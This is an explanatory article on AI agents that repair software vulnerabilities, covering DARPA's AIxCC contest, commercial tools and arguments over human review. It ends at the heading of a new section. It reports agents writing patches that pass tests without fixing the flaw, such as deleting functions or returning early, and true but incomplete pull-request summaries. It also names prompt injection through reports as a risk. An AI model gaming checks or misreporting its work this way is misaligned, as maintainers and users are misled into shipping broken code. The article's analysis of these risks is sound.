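# AI agents that fix software vulnerabilities: risks and oversight

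## What a vulnerability-fixing agent reads, writes and decides

A vulnerability remediation agent is an AI system that, given a security flaw in software, produces a code change meant to fix it. It uses a programmer's tools, such as code search, an editor, a compiler and a test runner. Its core is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, running in a loop. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, describes the loop as observing, reasoning and acting. The model reads the current state of the work, picks an action such as running a test, and reads the result before picking the next one. An agent can repeat this loop dozens of times on one flaw, and much of what it reads may come from people outside the project.

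### From report to release

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit to read or change data without permission, or to stop the software working. The CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) keeps an international catalogue of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and gives each one a number, such as CVE-2022-1276, so that people know they are referring to the same flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the organisation best placed to assign the number, often the software's own supplier, gets the first chance to do so. The organisation that assigns the number also publishes a short record, which must name at least one affected product and should list the fixed versions, though a flaw can receive a number before a fix exists.

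An advisory is a notice that describes a vulnerability, the versions it affects and often the recommended fix. A patch is the code change that fixes the vulnerability.

GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities* describes the usual process for projects hosted on GitHub. The finder of a flaw reports it privately to the maintainers, who can accept changes into the project. The maintainers confirm the flaw, write a fix and check it. The fix normally enters the project as a pull request, a proposed change that awaits review. Once a maintainer merges it, the build pipeline (the automated system that tests, packages and releases code) produces a new version, and the maintainers publish an advisory about the flaw.

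Users are still exposed at that point. Most programs contain libraries that other people wrote, and each program that uses the flawed library has to move to the fixed version. An agent can therefore repair the flawed code itself or work downstream, in a project that depends on that code. Downstream work is often a one-line change of version number, which GitHub's Dependabot tool has long proposed automatically. Sometimes, though, the new version breaks the code that calls it. In such cases, according to GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* (2026), a user can now assign the Dependabot alert to an agent, which reads the advisory, looks at how the project uses the library, and proposes the wider changes.

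### A missing length check, step by step

Lantern, an invented image library, reads files that can each carry a caption of up to 64 bytes. The start of each file gives the caption's length. Lantern sets aside 64 bytes of memory and copies in a caption of the given length without checking that it fits. A file with an overlong caption therefore makes Lantern write past the end of that memory, which crashes the program and might let an attacker do worse. The code that draws thumbnails and the code that shows the full picture both copy captions this way.

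The agent starts by reading a report. Here, a stranger writes that Lantern crashes when it makes a thumbnail of the attached file. That file is the proof of concept (PoC), an input that shows someone can trigger the flaw. Sometimes there is no human reporter. Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) built *PatchIsland*, a system that takes crashes directly from fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs until one makes it fail. Fuzzers find the same flaw repeatedly, so PatchIsland first tests each new crash against the patches it already has and drops the crash if one of them stops it.

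Next the agent reproduces the fault, because otherwise it could not tell later whether its change did anything. It builds a test version of Lantern with a sanitizer, a tool that reports memory errors when they happen, and opens the attached file. If the report has no usable PoC, the agent may have to make one. The system in *EviRepair* (2026) starts from a sparse report and the project's code. One of its agents builds a program that triggers the fault and a check on how the software should behave after the repair.

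The agent then looks for the root cause, the mistake that makes the vulnerability possible. The sanitizer's report lists the function that crashed and the functions that called it, and in Lantern's case all of them belong to the thumbnail code. The mistake is in a separate routine, which reads the start of the file and accepts any length it finds there. Real flaws can also cause crashes away from the mistake. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language, where the crash appeared in the component that runs programs but the error was in the compiler that had prepared them. The system in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) helps its patch agent search by giving it the sanitizer report, a shortlist of twenty pieces of source code, and read-only tools for browsing the rest.

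The agent now chooses what change to write. It could add the length check to the thumbnail code, where the crash happened. It could add the check to the routine that reads the length, which would protect both parts of Lantern. Or it could delete captions altogether. Adding the check to the thumbnail code is a surface-level fix, because the reported file no longer causes a crash but the full-picture view is still vulnerable. *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this mistake "patch the exploit".

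One would hope to catch it in testing. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, the agent edits a fresh copy of the project, and after each edit a verifier compiles the program with a sanitizer, replays the original PoC, and runs the project's existing tests. If any check fails, the agent sees the failure and tries again, for up to 150 turns. The run ends the first time a patch passes all three checks, so the agent gets no reward for looking further. Lantern's thumbnail patch passes all three, so the run ends.

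The last step is to submit the patch. The agent described in GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) typically takes two to four minutes to generate a fix. It reruns the security scan that raised the alert, then opens a draft pull request that summarizes the fix, explains why it closes the alert, and lists the checks it ran. For Lantern, the summary might read: "Adds a length check to the thumbnail code. The reported file no longer crashes. All tests pass." This is all true, but a maintainer reading it would not learn that the full-picture view exists. In most products a person then decides whether to merge the patch, but some set-ups skip this step.

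### Plausible and correct patches

A patch that passes every automatic check applied to it, whether or not it is correct, is usually called a plausible patch. A correct patch removes the vulnerability on all paths through the program and leaves intended behaviour unchanged. Lantern's thumbnail patch is plausible but incorrect, and so is deleting captions if no test checks them. Kim and colleagues encountered this second kind of patch during development. Some of their agents were quick to remove a function or make it return early, and such patches passed in projects with few tests. They responded by prioritising the agents that more often produced correct work.

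A check in the right place can still be wrong. If it rejects captions of exactly 64 bytes, which Lantern is supposed to accept, it fixes the vulnerability but stops some users' captions from working.

Nobody has a general test for whether a patch is correct. CSET cites computer science results showing that no algorithm can decide, for arbitrary programs, whether some path leads to an exploitable state. Researchers therefore use approximate tests. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) counts a patch as successful if it closes all known exploit paths and makes no erroneous change to behaviour, so a patch can pass while leaving an undiscovered path open. Shen and colleagues try many crashing inputs instead of one. They also run ordinary inputs through the patched program and compare the results with those of a copy that has a hand-checked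 reference fix. This is much stricter than replaying a PoC, but it requires a reference fix, which doesn't yet exist for a newly found flaw.

### Who can write what the agent reads

Remediation agents read far more than their own project's code, so they may read text that the project's maintainers have not accepted.

| What the agent reads | Where it comes in | Who outside the project can write it |
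|---|---|---|
| Private vulnerability report | Taking in the report | Any user of the hosting site, if the project has switched the feature on |
| Advisory and CVE record | Taking in the report, finding the cause | Often the finder of the flaw, at least in draft; others can propose edits |
| Issues and their comments | Taking in the report, finding the cause | On most public projects, anyone with an account |
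| PoC | Reproducing the fault, testing | Whoever reported the flaw, unless a fuzzer or the agent made it |
| Source code, with its comments and documentation | Finding the cause, writing the change | Past contributors, once a maintainer accepted their work |
| Dependency files and the libraries they name | Reproducing the fault, writing the change | Maintainers control the list; outsiders write the libraries |
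| Compiler, sanitizer and test output | Every step that runs code | Nobody directly, though output can repeat text from a PoC or a library |

These channels have different safeguards. According to GitHub's *Privately reporting a security vulnerability*, one person can send at most five private reports a day to a single project, unless its maintainers have marked that person as trusted. By default, the form also asks for a proof of concept. The limit reduces spam but does not affect whether a given report is accurate. Anyone can suggest an edit to a published advisory in GitHub's advisory database, and GitHub's curation team reviews the suggestion.

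An agent may also read official-looking text that was written by a stranger. According to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the description in a CVE entry may come from the person who reported the flaw. If the supplier refuses to request a CVE number or does not answer, MITRE, the non-profit that runs much of the CVE Program, will accept a request from the finder once it judges the claim unique and valid. Suppliers sometimes dispute such entries after publication. A CVE number therefore means that an authorised organisation judged the flaw to be real, but it does not guarantee that every sentence in the description is accurate.

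A bug report can mislead the agent even when the reporter is honest. The stranger who reported the Lantern crash mentioned thumbnails because that is where the crash occurred, but the word leads the agent to the wrong part of the code.

### What the agent can change, and with whose credentials

While an agent edits a private copy of the code, its mistakes stay in that copy, so their consequences depend on what the agent may do afterwards. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) points out that autonomy is a matter of authority, not skill, because two agents can run on the same model and differ only in whether a person must approve an action first. Remediation agents can usefully be divided into four degrees of autonomy.

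The least autonomous agents only suggest fixes. They need only read access to the code, and a developer who accepts a suggestion commits it under their own name.

An agent with more access can open a pull request, using an account that is allowed to propose changes to the project. On GitHub, a person usually starts the process. According to GitHub's *Dependabot alerts*, only people who can already write to the project can assign alerts. GitLab's *Agentic SAST Vulnerability Resolution* describes a system that starts automatically when a scan of the main code finishes. It examines each serious finding, sets aside the likely false alarms and proposes fixes for the rest. The project has to let a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, submit code. In Atlassian's *Vulnerability fixes with agentic pipelines*, the agent works inside the project's build environment, and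 engineers decide whether to merge its fixes. Build environments often hold credentials for publishing software, which the agent may be able to reach unless the team has kept them out.

At the third degree, the agent's change merges after automatic checks, without human review. Aikido's *Auto-Merge Autofix Pull Requests* describes one security vendor's version, which uses the merge features built into code-hosting sites. The project's owners choose the conditions for merging. The feature requires a protected branch and a test pipeline on GitLab, while on GitHub Aikido "strongly" recommends protection rules for the branch. The arrangement is therefore roughly as safe as those conditions, and if they only require a change to pass the project's tests, a plausible patch will merge.

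Agents with the most freedom also deploy their fixes, which requires credentials for the live system or for publishing a release. *CVE remediation*, a guide from the consultancy VirtusLab, describes a pipeline that starts when a vulnerability is announced. It finds the affected projects, applies the fix, runs the tests and ships the result to production. The fix in this pipeline is typically a new version number, a much smaller change than new code.

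These degrees do not measure how long an agent works alone. In the final of AIxCC, a US government contest for autonomous security systems, PatchIsland ran without human intervention. The organisers then checked its patches by hand, and none reached a user on the agent's decision alone.

### Risks and views

Nie and colleagues conclude that the field has built agents that can act before building agents with limited authority. This brings four risks. First, outsiders may steer an agent through what it reads, including by prompt injection, in which the system mistakes planted text for instructions. Second, fixes may be subtly wrong. Wheeler, in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, warns that they can cover only a special case, add new flaws or break working features, especially when the vulnerability is complex. Third, a bad fix can spread through the software supply chain, the libraries,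 tools and services that would carry Lantern's faulty patch into every program that uses Lantern. Fourth, reviewers may trust the agent too much and check its changes less closely than its error rate warrants. People who weigh these risks differently hold four views on how much freedom agents should have. Some want agents to fix flaws without waiting for people, because attackers will not wait. Others insist on a human decision for every fix. A third group cares more about restricting what the agent can read and change than about who approves the patch, and a fourth would put machine-checked evidence ahead of human review.

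## The case for agents that fix without waiting for people

People who want agents to fix flaws on their own begin with the need for speed. Software grows faster than the number of people able to check it, AI makes flaws easier to find, and attackers can use the same tools. If a machine finds a flaw within an hour but the fix waits a week for a busy volunteer, most of the exposure comes from the wait. They conclude that every step has to be automatic, because any step left to a person slows down the whole process.

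The most prominent advocates work at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its director, Stephen Winchell, calls insecure software "a problem that is beyond human scale" in DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025). Andrew Carney, who ran the agency's contest for autonomous security systems, says in the same episode that plenty of people are already automating the search for flaws, but that patches aren't produced quickly enough. Michael Brown of the security firm Trail of Bits adds that defenders have to protect everything all the time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. The contest's winning team argues in *ATLANTIS* (2025) that software keeps getting more complex and that searches that depend on people can't keep up.

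Some advocates also have a commercial interest. Theori, which came third in the contest, now sells its system under the name Xint, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Aikido sells the automatic merging feature described earlier. Trail of Bits gives its system away but makes its money from security services, so its description of that system as "production-ready" deserves more caution than the contest scores, which the organisers recorded.

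One proposal is to let an agent write and test a patch without a person, and another is to let it merge the patch too. Carney mostly argues for letting agents write patches unattended. In OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast from an industry body for open-source security, he talks about giving maintainers a "candidate patch" and says he wants to see automated patching in more development tools. Aikido's feature also merges patches. Speed is a reason for both approaches, but writing patches unattended is much easier to defend because an unmerged patch can't break anyone's software.

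### What DARPA asked the machines to do

DARPA had already tested fully autonomous machines in its Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016. The machines had to find, exploit and patch flaws in compiled programs. *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017) reported that they exploited only 20 of the 87 vulnerable programs, and proposed bringing people back in to help them.

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) ran from 2023 to 2025. Its targets were real open-source projects, and entrants could use language models. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final. Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, says human interaction was "strictly prohibited". The fullest account is *SoK* (2026) by Zhang, Park and colleagues, among them contest organisers and members of three teams, including the winning team.

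The final lasted about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers issued 53 challenge projects, each a version of a real program such as curl or Wireshark, and scored 48 of them. The other five lacked harnesses, the small programs that feed test inputs into the code. Systems had twelve hours to search the whole program in 16 of the scored projects, and six hours to examine a recent change in the other 32. The organisers had planted 63 flaws across these projects, most of them newly written so that no language model could have seen them in training.

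A correct patch earned up to 6 points and a PoC up to 2. Systems could also earn up to 1 point for judging whether a scanning tool's alert was genuine, and up to 7 for correctly linking the patch, PoC and alert for the same flaw. A wrong link could lose them as many points. Answers lost value over time, falling to half marks at the deadline. The organisers tested each patch against the PoCs of all seven teams, so a patch that stopped only the crash its own system had found could still fail.

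### How the top three systems differed

All seven systems followed roughly the same loop of diagnosis, patching and testing as the Lantern example, then removed duplicate patches and submitted the rest. The top three differed mainly in how much of the work they left to the language model.

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, gave its system, Atlantis, eight patching agents of different designs so that one might fix a flaw that another could not. Two of them were off-the-shelf coding agents. Atlantis stopped as soon as one agent produced a patch that passed validation. Before submitting the patch, it replayed more PoCs than the agent had used while writing it.

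Trail of Bits gave the model less freedom. Its engineers laid out Buttercup's workflow in advance and used language models only where conventional tools fell short. One agent looked for the root cause, the next chose a strategy, another wrote the code, and the last studied failures and advised on the next attempt. The team also avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it expected cheaper models to be good enough if the problem was broken into small enough pieces.

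Theori's RoboDuck gave the model the most freedom. It started from suspected flaws, and its patching agent could send questions about the code to a helper agent. RoboDuck also wrote patches for suspected flaws that it could not trigger, so it had no PoC to test them against. To limit the damage, it held these patches for at least 45 minutes, then decided whether to send them based on how its tested patches had fared.

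### Results, and why the counts disagree

In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, the average was two hours, according to Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, and the systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15. Most of the models the finalists used, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, are much less capable than those of late 2026, so the same designs would probably do better now.

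Early reports, including the one from Axios, give 70 planted flaws, with 77% found and 61% patched. DARPA later corrected the total to 63. The number of flaws found and patched stayed the same, so the shares rose to 86% and 68%. (DARPA's text calls the 68% a share of the flaws identified, but 43 is 68% of all 63 and 80% of the 54 found.)

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these and 11 patches when it announced the winners. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports 27 issues that outside engineers reproduced. The higher numbers probably reflect further sorting after the ceremony. They also include bugs that the affected projects don't regard as security problems. For example, the Apache POI project, which maintains a library for reading Office documents, warns users to expect any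 kind of exception when the library processes a file, so it doesn't count such an exception as a vulnerability.

DARPA's figure of about $152 per task is easily misread as the price of a patch, but Carney's slides define a task as any success, whether a PoC, a patch, a judged alert or a set of linked findings. Even so, the figure looks low. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, and the tallies from Zhang and colleagues come to roughly 430 correct submissions after duplicates are removed, or more than $800 each. The $152 average may include duplicates, since one team's system produced over 1,200 PoCs for a single flaw. Team Atlanta spent about $3,300 per correct patch, including what its system spent on finding flaws. That is still far less than the largest bug bounties, which DARPA says run to hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the economic argument holds even though $152 is too little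 to budget for each fix.

### What a wrong patch cost

AIxCC penalised wrong answers through an accuracy multiplier. On each challenge, the organisers multiplied a team's points by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of its submissions on that challenge that were correct. At 90% accuracy the loss is negligible. At 50% it is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, and at 40% it is about 13%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers wanted to leave teams room to experiment.

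The formula made guessing worthwhile. Suppose a team has earned 8 points on a challenge with a correct PoC and a correct patch, and its system then submits a speculative patch for a second suspected flaw. If that patch is wrong, two of the team's three submissions are correct and it loses about 0.1 points, but if the patch is right, the team gains between 3 and 6. Leaving linked findings aside, the guess raises the team's expected score even if it has only a few percent chance of being right.

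The tradeoff is very different for a live project. A project that merges one correct patch and one wrong one has fixed a flaw but also shipped a bad change to its users, and the fix does not offset 94% of the harm. An agent tuned to win AIxCC would therefore submit far more patches than a maintainer would want to merge, or even read.

The penalty still affected the top rankings. Only 20 of the 63 patches that counted towards Theori's accuracy were correct, mostly because of bursts of invalid submissions on one or two challenges. This lost the team about 16 points and dropped it from second place to third, a difference of $1.5 million in prize money. But Theori still came third in the world's largest contest of this kind with about two-thirds of its counted patches wrong. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits were much more accurate, though about one in six of Team Atlanta's counted patches and one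 in five of Trail of Bits' were wrong.

### Systems that stopped working

Reliability decided much of the ranking. Carney's slides supply the share of correct submissions below, and the rest comes from Zhang and colleagues.

| Team | Final score | Correct submissions | Total spending | Known trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 91% | $103,300 | Produced nothing on the Apache POI challenges |
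| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 89% | $39,600 | Scores levelled off after the third of seven phases |
| Theori | 210.7 | 44% | $31,800 | Scores levelled off after the fourth phase |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 54% | $75,400 | Bursts of invalid submissions |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 95% | $57,800 | Several faults, including a wrong budget setting |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 89% | $39,800 | A submission bug lost most of its patch points |
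| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 43% | $7,800 | Its central scheduler ran out of memory |

Wireshark, a large program for inspecting network traffic, was the most likely cause of the trouble at Trail of Bits and Theori. Its compiled test programs took up about a terabyte of disk. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which patching design is best.

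DARPA's contest is better evidence about leaving an agent alone. Kim and colleagues, who built Atlantis's patching component, warn that any one failure can halt a system that has to run continuously. In an ordinary company an engineer would notice a full disk, clear it and restart the agent, but the contest's rules barred this. Taesoo Kim, who led the winning Team Atlanta, recalls in DARPA's podcast that the team found a serious fault six hours before the deadline and was up at 5 a.m. fixing it.

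Atlantis's failure on Apache POI is more worrying for a live project than a crash would be. The system kept signaling that it was running but showed no other activity, so a company relying on it would have believed its code was still protected. Supporters of autonomy can still argue that people don't need to approve each fix, but they have to accept that someone must check that the agent is working.

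### From the contest to live projects

AIxCC showed that a machine can take unfamiliar code and produce tested patches for days without human intervention. Work since the final suggests that this carries over to ordinary software. DARPA offered the finalists further prizes for fixing flaws in important projects, and by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Linux, Android and SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Carney says that some of the patches were nearly identical to those the maintainers later committed.

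People stayed involved throughout that work, however. During the contest the patches went to a scoring system, and no project merged them. Before the real flaws went to maintainers, engineers at the security firm Ada Logics reproduced each one, because Woeste and others wanted to avoid adding to the flood of low-quality reports maintainers already receive. Woeste reports that Fuzzing Brain's system has since found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36. Maintainers had not confirmed 19 of the 26 unpatched findings as vulnerabilities, so the missing patches do not prove that people are the bottleneck. An agent with permission to merge would have changed the code for those 19 anyway.

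The contest also had no attackers. Everything the systems read came from the organisers or from ordinary project code, and nobody tried to plant instructions for the agents. The closest test was a set of 13 scanner alerts, five of which were false. Atlantis accepted two of the false alerts because it wrongly matched them to crashes it had found elsewhere. The organisers wrote the alerts to test judgement, so the results give little idea of how often an agent would go wrong on a report written to mislead it.

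## The case for a human decision on every fix

People who hold this view would let agents find flaws, write patches and test them, but they want a person who knows the code to read each patch, accept or reject it, and take responsibility for the result. In the Lantern example, a maintainer who remembers that the full-picture view also copies captions would reject the thumbnail patch within a minute, even though it passed every test.

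In the OpenSSF guide, Wheeler gives a mild version of this advice, telling developers not to presume that an agent's fix is right. Wheeler compares AI systems to junior developers, who write straightforward code well but lack local context. For example, whether Lantern should accept a caption of exactly 64 bytes depends on what its makers promised users, which may not appear anywhere in the code. Mierczuk and colleagues, at the password company 1Password, got few good patches when they tested two leading models on six complex flaws. They take a stricter view than Wheeler and think agents need tight constraints and oversight from skilled engineers who know the codebase.

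Wheeler also quotes a passage from their paper that counts against this view. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that judging a patch for a complex flaw often takes at least as much understanding as writing a good one. If they are right, the agent's draft saves the reviewer hardly any time on such flaws, and reviewing many bad drafts wastes time. Wheeler adds that many flaws are much easier because the fix is in one line or a few neighbouring ones, and that agents are good at these once they know what needs fixing. Review therefore takes longest on complex flaws, where the agent is more likely to be wrong and review matters most.

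### Where the makers put the person

Google's CodeMender began as a research project. According to Popa and Flynn's *Introducing CodeMender* (2025), it contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to the maintainers, who then decided for themselves whether to accept it.

In the preview of CodeMender that businesses have been able to try since July 2026, the customer's own developers review the fixes. As Gerstenhaber and Viernickel explain in *Now in preview* (2026), the agent scans the code and confirms each flaw by running a working exploit in a sandbox. It then writes a patch, and a language model checks that the patch doesn't disrupt the application. According to Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed*, CodeMender never applies a patch to version control itself, and a developer must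 approve every change. Google Cloud also advertises CodeMender as a way to "eliminate manual verification and patching", which is hard to reconcile with that rule. A team that buys it for that reason is unlikely to review closely. In November, while CodeMender was still in preview, Google added human checks on writing local files and running commands, as Pogorelec reported in *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (2026).

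Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a loop for fixing Chrome vulnerabilities in which one agent proposes several fixes, a critic agent evaluates them, and other agents write tests. A developer then reviews the result. Chrome 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Models now draft candidate fixes for most of Chrome's vulnerabilities, though Google doesn't say how many of the 1,072 fixes started as model drafts. Human review can evidently keep up with this volume when a company pays enough developers, but few open-source projects can afford that.

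OpenAI's first agent for fixing vulnerabilities, Aardvark, appeared in October 2025 and later became Codex Security. It attached a proposed patch to its findings and left the decision to a person. In 2026 OpenAI started Daybreak, a wider security programme. It includes Patch the Planet, in which engineers from Trail of Bits use OpenAI's models to help open-source projects. Trail of Bits' own system ran without people in DARPA's contest, but here its engineers check every finding by hand. They reproduce the flaw, compare it with the project's documentation, remove duplicates and correct the severity, then develop a patch. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that these checks are needed because models that are very good at finding flaws also raise many false alarms. Maintainers still control which patches they deploy.

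*Introducing Patch the Planet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports that the engineers opened 64 pull requests across 19 projects in the first week, and that maintainers had already merged 37 of them. These figures don't give an acceptance rate for AI-written security patches, because some of the pull requests added tests, scanning tools or new features. Trail of Bits says its best contributions were arguably not bug or security fixes. The firm's list of that week's work (2026) also includes eight merged fixes for aiohttp, a Python networking library, that the library's own maintainers wrote within hours after reading private reports.

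The running totals are much larger, with Trail of Bits now counting 2,055 issues in 72 codebases and 679 written patches. Maintainers have merged 472 of those patches so far, about 70%, so they evidently find them useful. The other 207 are still open. Trail of Bits lists the remaining 1,376 issues as awaiting a patch, but this probably overstates the backlog, because it also counts reports that it closed during triage. In a comment that Trail of Bits chose to publish, one maintainer says that the patches worked and needed only minor tweaks. The maintainer adds that other AI-generated reports are usually right that a bug exists but almost always wrong about the project's security model, which is Wheeler's point about local context.

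OpenAI has also left people out of the earlier steps. *A thousand fewer paths to root*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes an autonomous pipeline that found and validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each flaw could give an ordinary user full control of the machine. The pipeline wrote patches for all of them at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Kernel maintainers still decide what enters Linux. Maintainers also kept the decision when a security firm working with Patch the Planet found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. They led the fixes and the release, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* update of October 2026.

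Anthropic's Claude Code Security, released as a limited preview in February 2026, also requires a developer to approve any change before it is merged. Claude searches the code, rechecks its findings to weed out false alarms and suggests patches. Anthropic said at launch that its team had used Claude to find more than 500 flaws in open-source projects, but that figure counts findings rather than accepted fixes. Anthropic's later Project Glasswing has a backlog of unfixed flaws too.

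A developer also has to commit each fix that GitHub's Copilot Autofix suggests, but this need not take long. In GitHub's 2024 trial, developers took a median of 28 minutes to commit a suggested fix, compared with an hour and a half to fix an alert by hand. Some of the difference may be because the tool did best on easy alerts.

### The MDASH pilot

Microsoft's MDASH uses teams of AI agents to find flaws and test whether attackers could exploit them (DiMolfetta, *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud*, 2026). In a pilot with GitHub, it produced thousands of raw findings, which the two companies cut to 99 private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, 2026).

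*開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, describes the checking in detail. A Microsoft security model ran the first scan, and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab then verified the findings by hand and worked out a solution for each before contacting the maintainers. The manual checks took an average of about two days per project.

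Two days is a surprisingly short time to review thousands of findings across six projects. Seven people could hardly reproduce several hundred findings per project in that time, so the researchers probably examined a shortlist after automatic filters and deduplication had discarded most of them. If the filters threw out a real flaw, no person would have noticed.

By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of those fixes had reached a released version. Microsoft also used MDASH on the Linux kernel. According to Zhang's *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (2026), the 59 reports led to 38 merged fixes and 33 CVE numbers. Both results suggest that maintainers take checked reports seriously. They don't show how much the human checking contributed, because neither project had a comparison group that received unchecked findings.

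### Who answers for a merged patch

A human decision also gives each change an owner. Many projects ask contributors to add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to every change. In Linux, which adopted the practice in 2004, the line refers to the Developer Certificate of Origin. By signing, contributors certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence, but not that the code works.

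Under the kernel project's guidance on AI coding assistants, an agent must not add a sign-off, because only a person can certify the statement it stands for. The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it, and should name the tool in a separate "Assisted-by" line. OpenAI's pipeline can therefore write 948 patches unattended, but a person would have to sign off each one submitted to the kernel.

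These rules have not kept AI-written fixes out of Linux. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, has said that AI fixes drove most of the progress in a recent kernel version (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*). In BPF, a part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports. Torvalds has also submitted an AI-assisted patch (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel*).

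Other projects have chosen different rules. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-assisted contributions in 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. QEMU, a program that imitates one computer on another, decided in 2025 to decline AI-generated code. Its maintainers argued that contributors could not credibly sign the certificate while the copyright status of such code was unsettled. Human review does not resolve that objection, because it applies even to a perfect patch that an expert has read carefully. LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, adopted a policy closer to the kernel's in early 2026. Contributors may use AI tools, but they must read and review the output before asking others to review it, and agents may not act in the project's spaces without a person's approval.

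The law puts responsibility on organisations. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, manufacturers of products that contain software must fix vulnerabilities "without delay" and test their products regularly. They must also take due care when they build in other people's components, including open-source ones. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell the component's maintainer and share the code for any fix it has written. The Act set the duty to report actively exploited flaws to start in September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours, and most other duties to start in December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

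Open-source stewards have lighter duties. These are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use. They must have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but the Act exempts them from fines. The Act doesn't cover volunteers who contribute code to a project that isn't their responsibility.

The Act does not require a person to approve each patch. A manufacturer could merge agents' fixes automatically and still comply if it tested them properly and accepted the consequences, and the duty to act without delay gives it a reason to do so. The Act therefore supports the view that somebody must answer for each fix, but not that they must have read it. Maintainers may also receive many more AI-written patches, since manufacturers have a duty to share fixes and will increasingly use agents to write them.

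### Too few people who know the code

Advocates of autonomy begin by objecting that there are too few qualified people to decide on every fix. Google's *This Week in Open Source for November 13, 2026* (2026) describes automated tools that write code and probe for flaws faster than maintainers can review pull requests. By mid-2025, according to slides from GitHub, about 20% of the reports sent to curl, a tool for transferring data, were AI slop and only about 5% were legitimate. The curl project stopped paying for reports in January 2026.

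Even good reports take time to understand. An ImageMagick maintainer who took part in the MDASH pilot told its organisers that understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, before any work on the fix. At that rate, one person would need roughly three to six months of full-time work to understand OpenAI's 948 kernel flaws. Linux has hundreds of maintainers to divide this work among, but many widely used libraries have only one or two volunteers.

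Supporters of human decisions reply that outsiders can do most of the work before a maintainer sees anything. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, points out that a bug report leaves the maintainer to reproduce the flaw, judge its severity, and write the fix and the tests. A good patch with tests leaves mainly the review. Maintainers can also reduce the number of bad reports by documenting what their project treats as a security flaw. Trail of Bits found that models rate everything as critical without guidance, and that they raised far fewer false alarms on one cryptography project because it had documented its security assumptions.

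This kind of help looks affordable for the most important software. Patch the Planet gives each selected codebase a week of one engineer's time. A thousand codebases would take 20 engineers about a year, which a large technology company could easily pay for. Engineers would have to repeat the work, because the code keeps changing and each new model finds flaws the last one missed.

Paying for outside engineers helps less with the final decision. They can confirm that a flaw is real and that a patch stops it, but they know less than maintainers about what a project has promised its users, and they usually leave before anyone discovers what the patch broke. A maintainer of Netty, a Java networking library in the MDASH pilot, said that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to fixing them, which depended entirely on maintainers' limited time. The pilot's results fit this. Maintainers received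 checked reports with proposed solutions, but had fixed only just over half of the flaws by mid-November.

The aiohttp maintainers fixed eight flaws within hours, so a human decision can be quick when an active maintainer knows the code. Some libraries that millions of people depend on have no such maintainer. In those cases, supporters of a human decision on every fix must either let an outsider who knows the code less well approve the patch or leave the flaw unfixed.

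## The case for restricting what the agent can read and change

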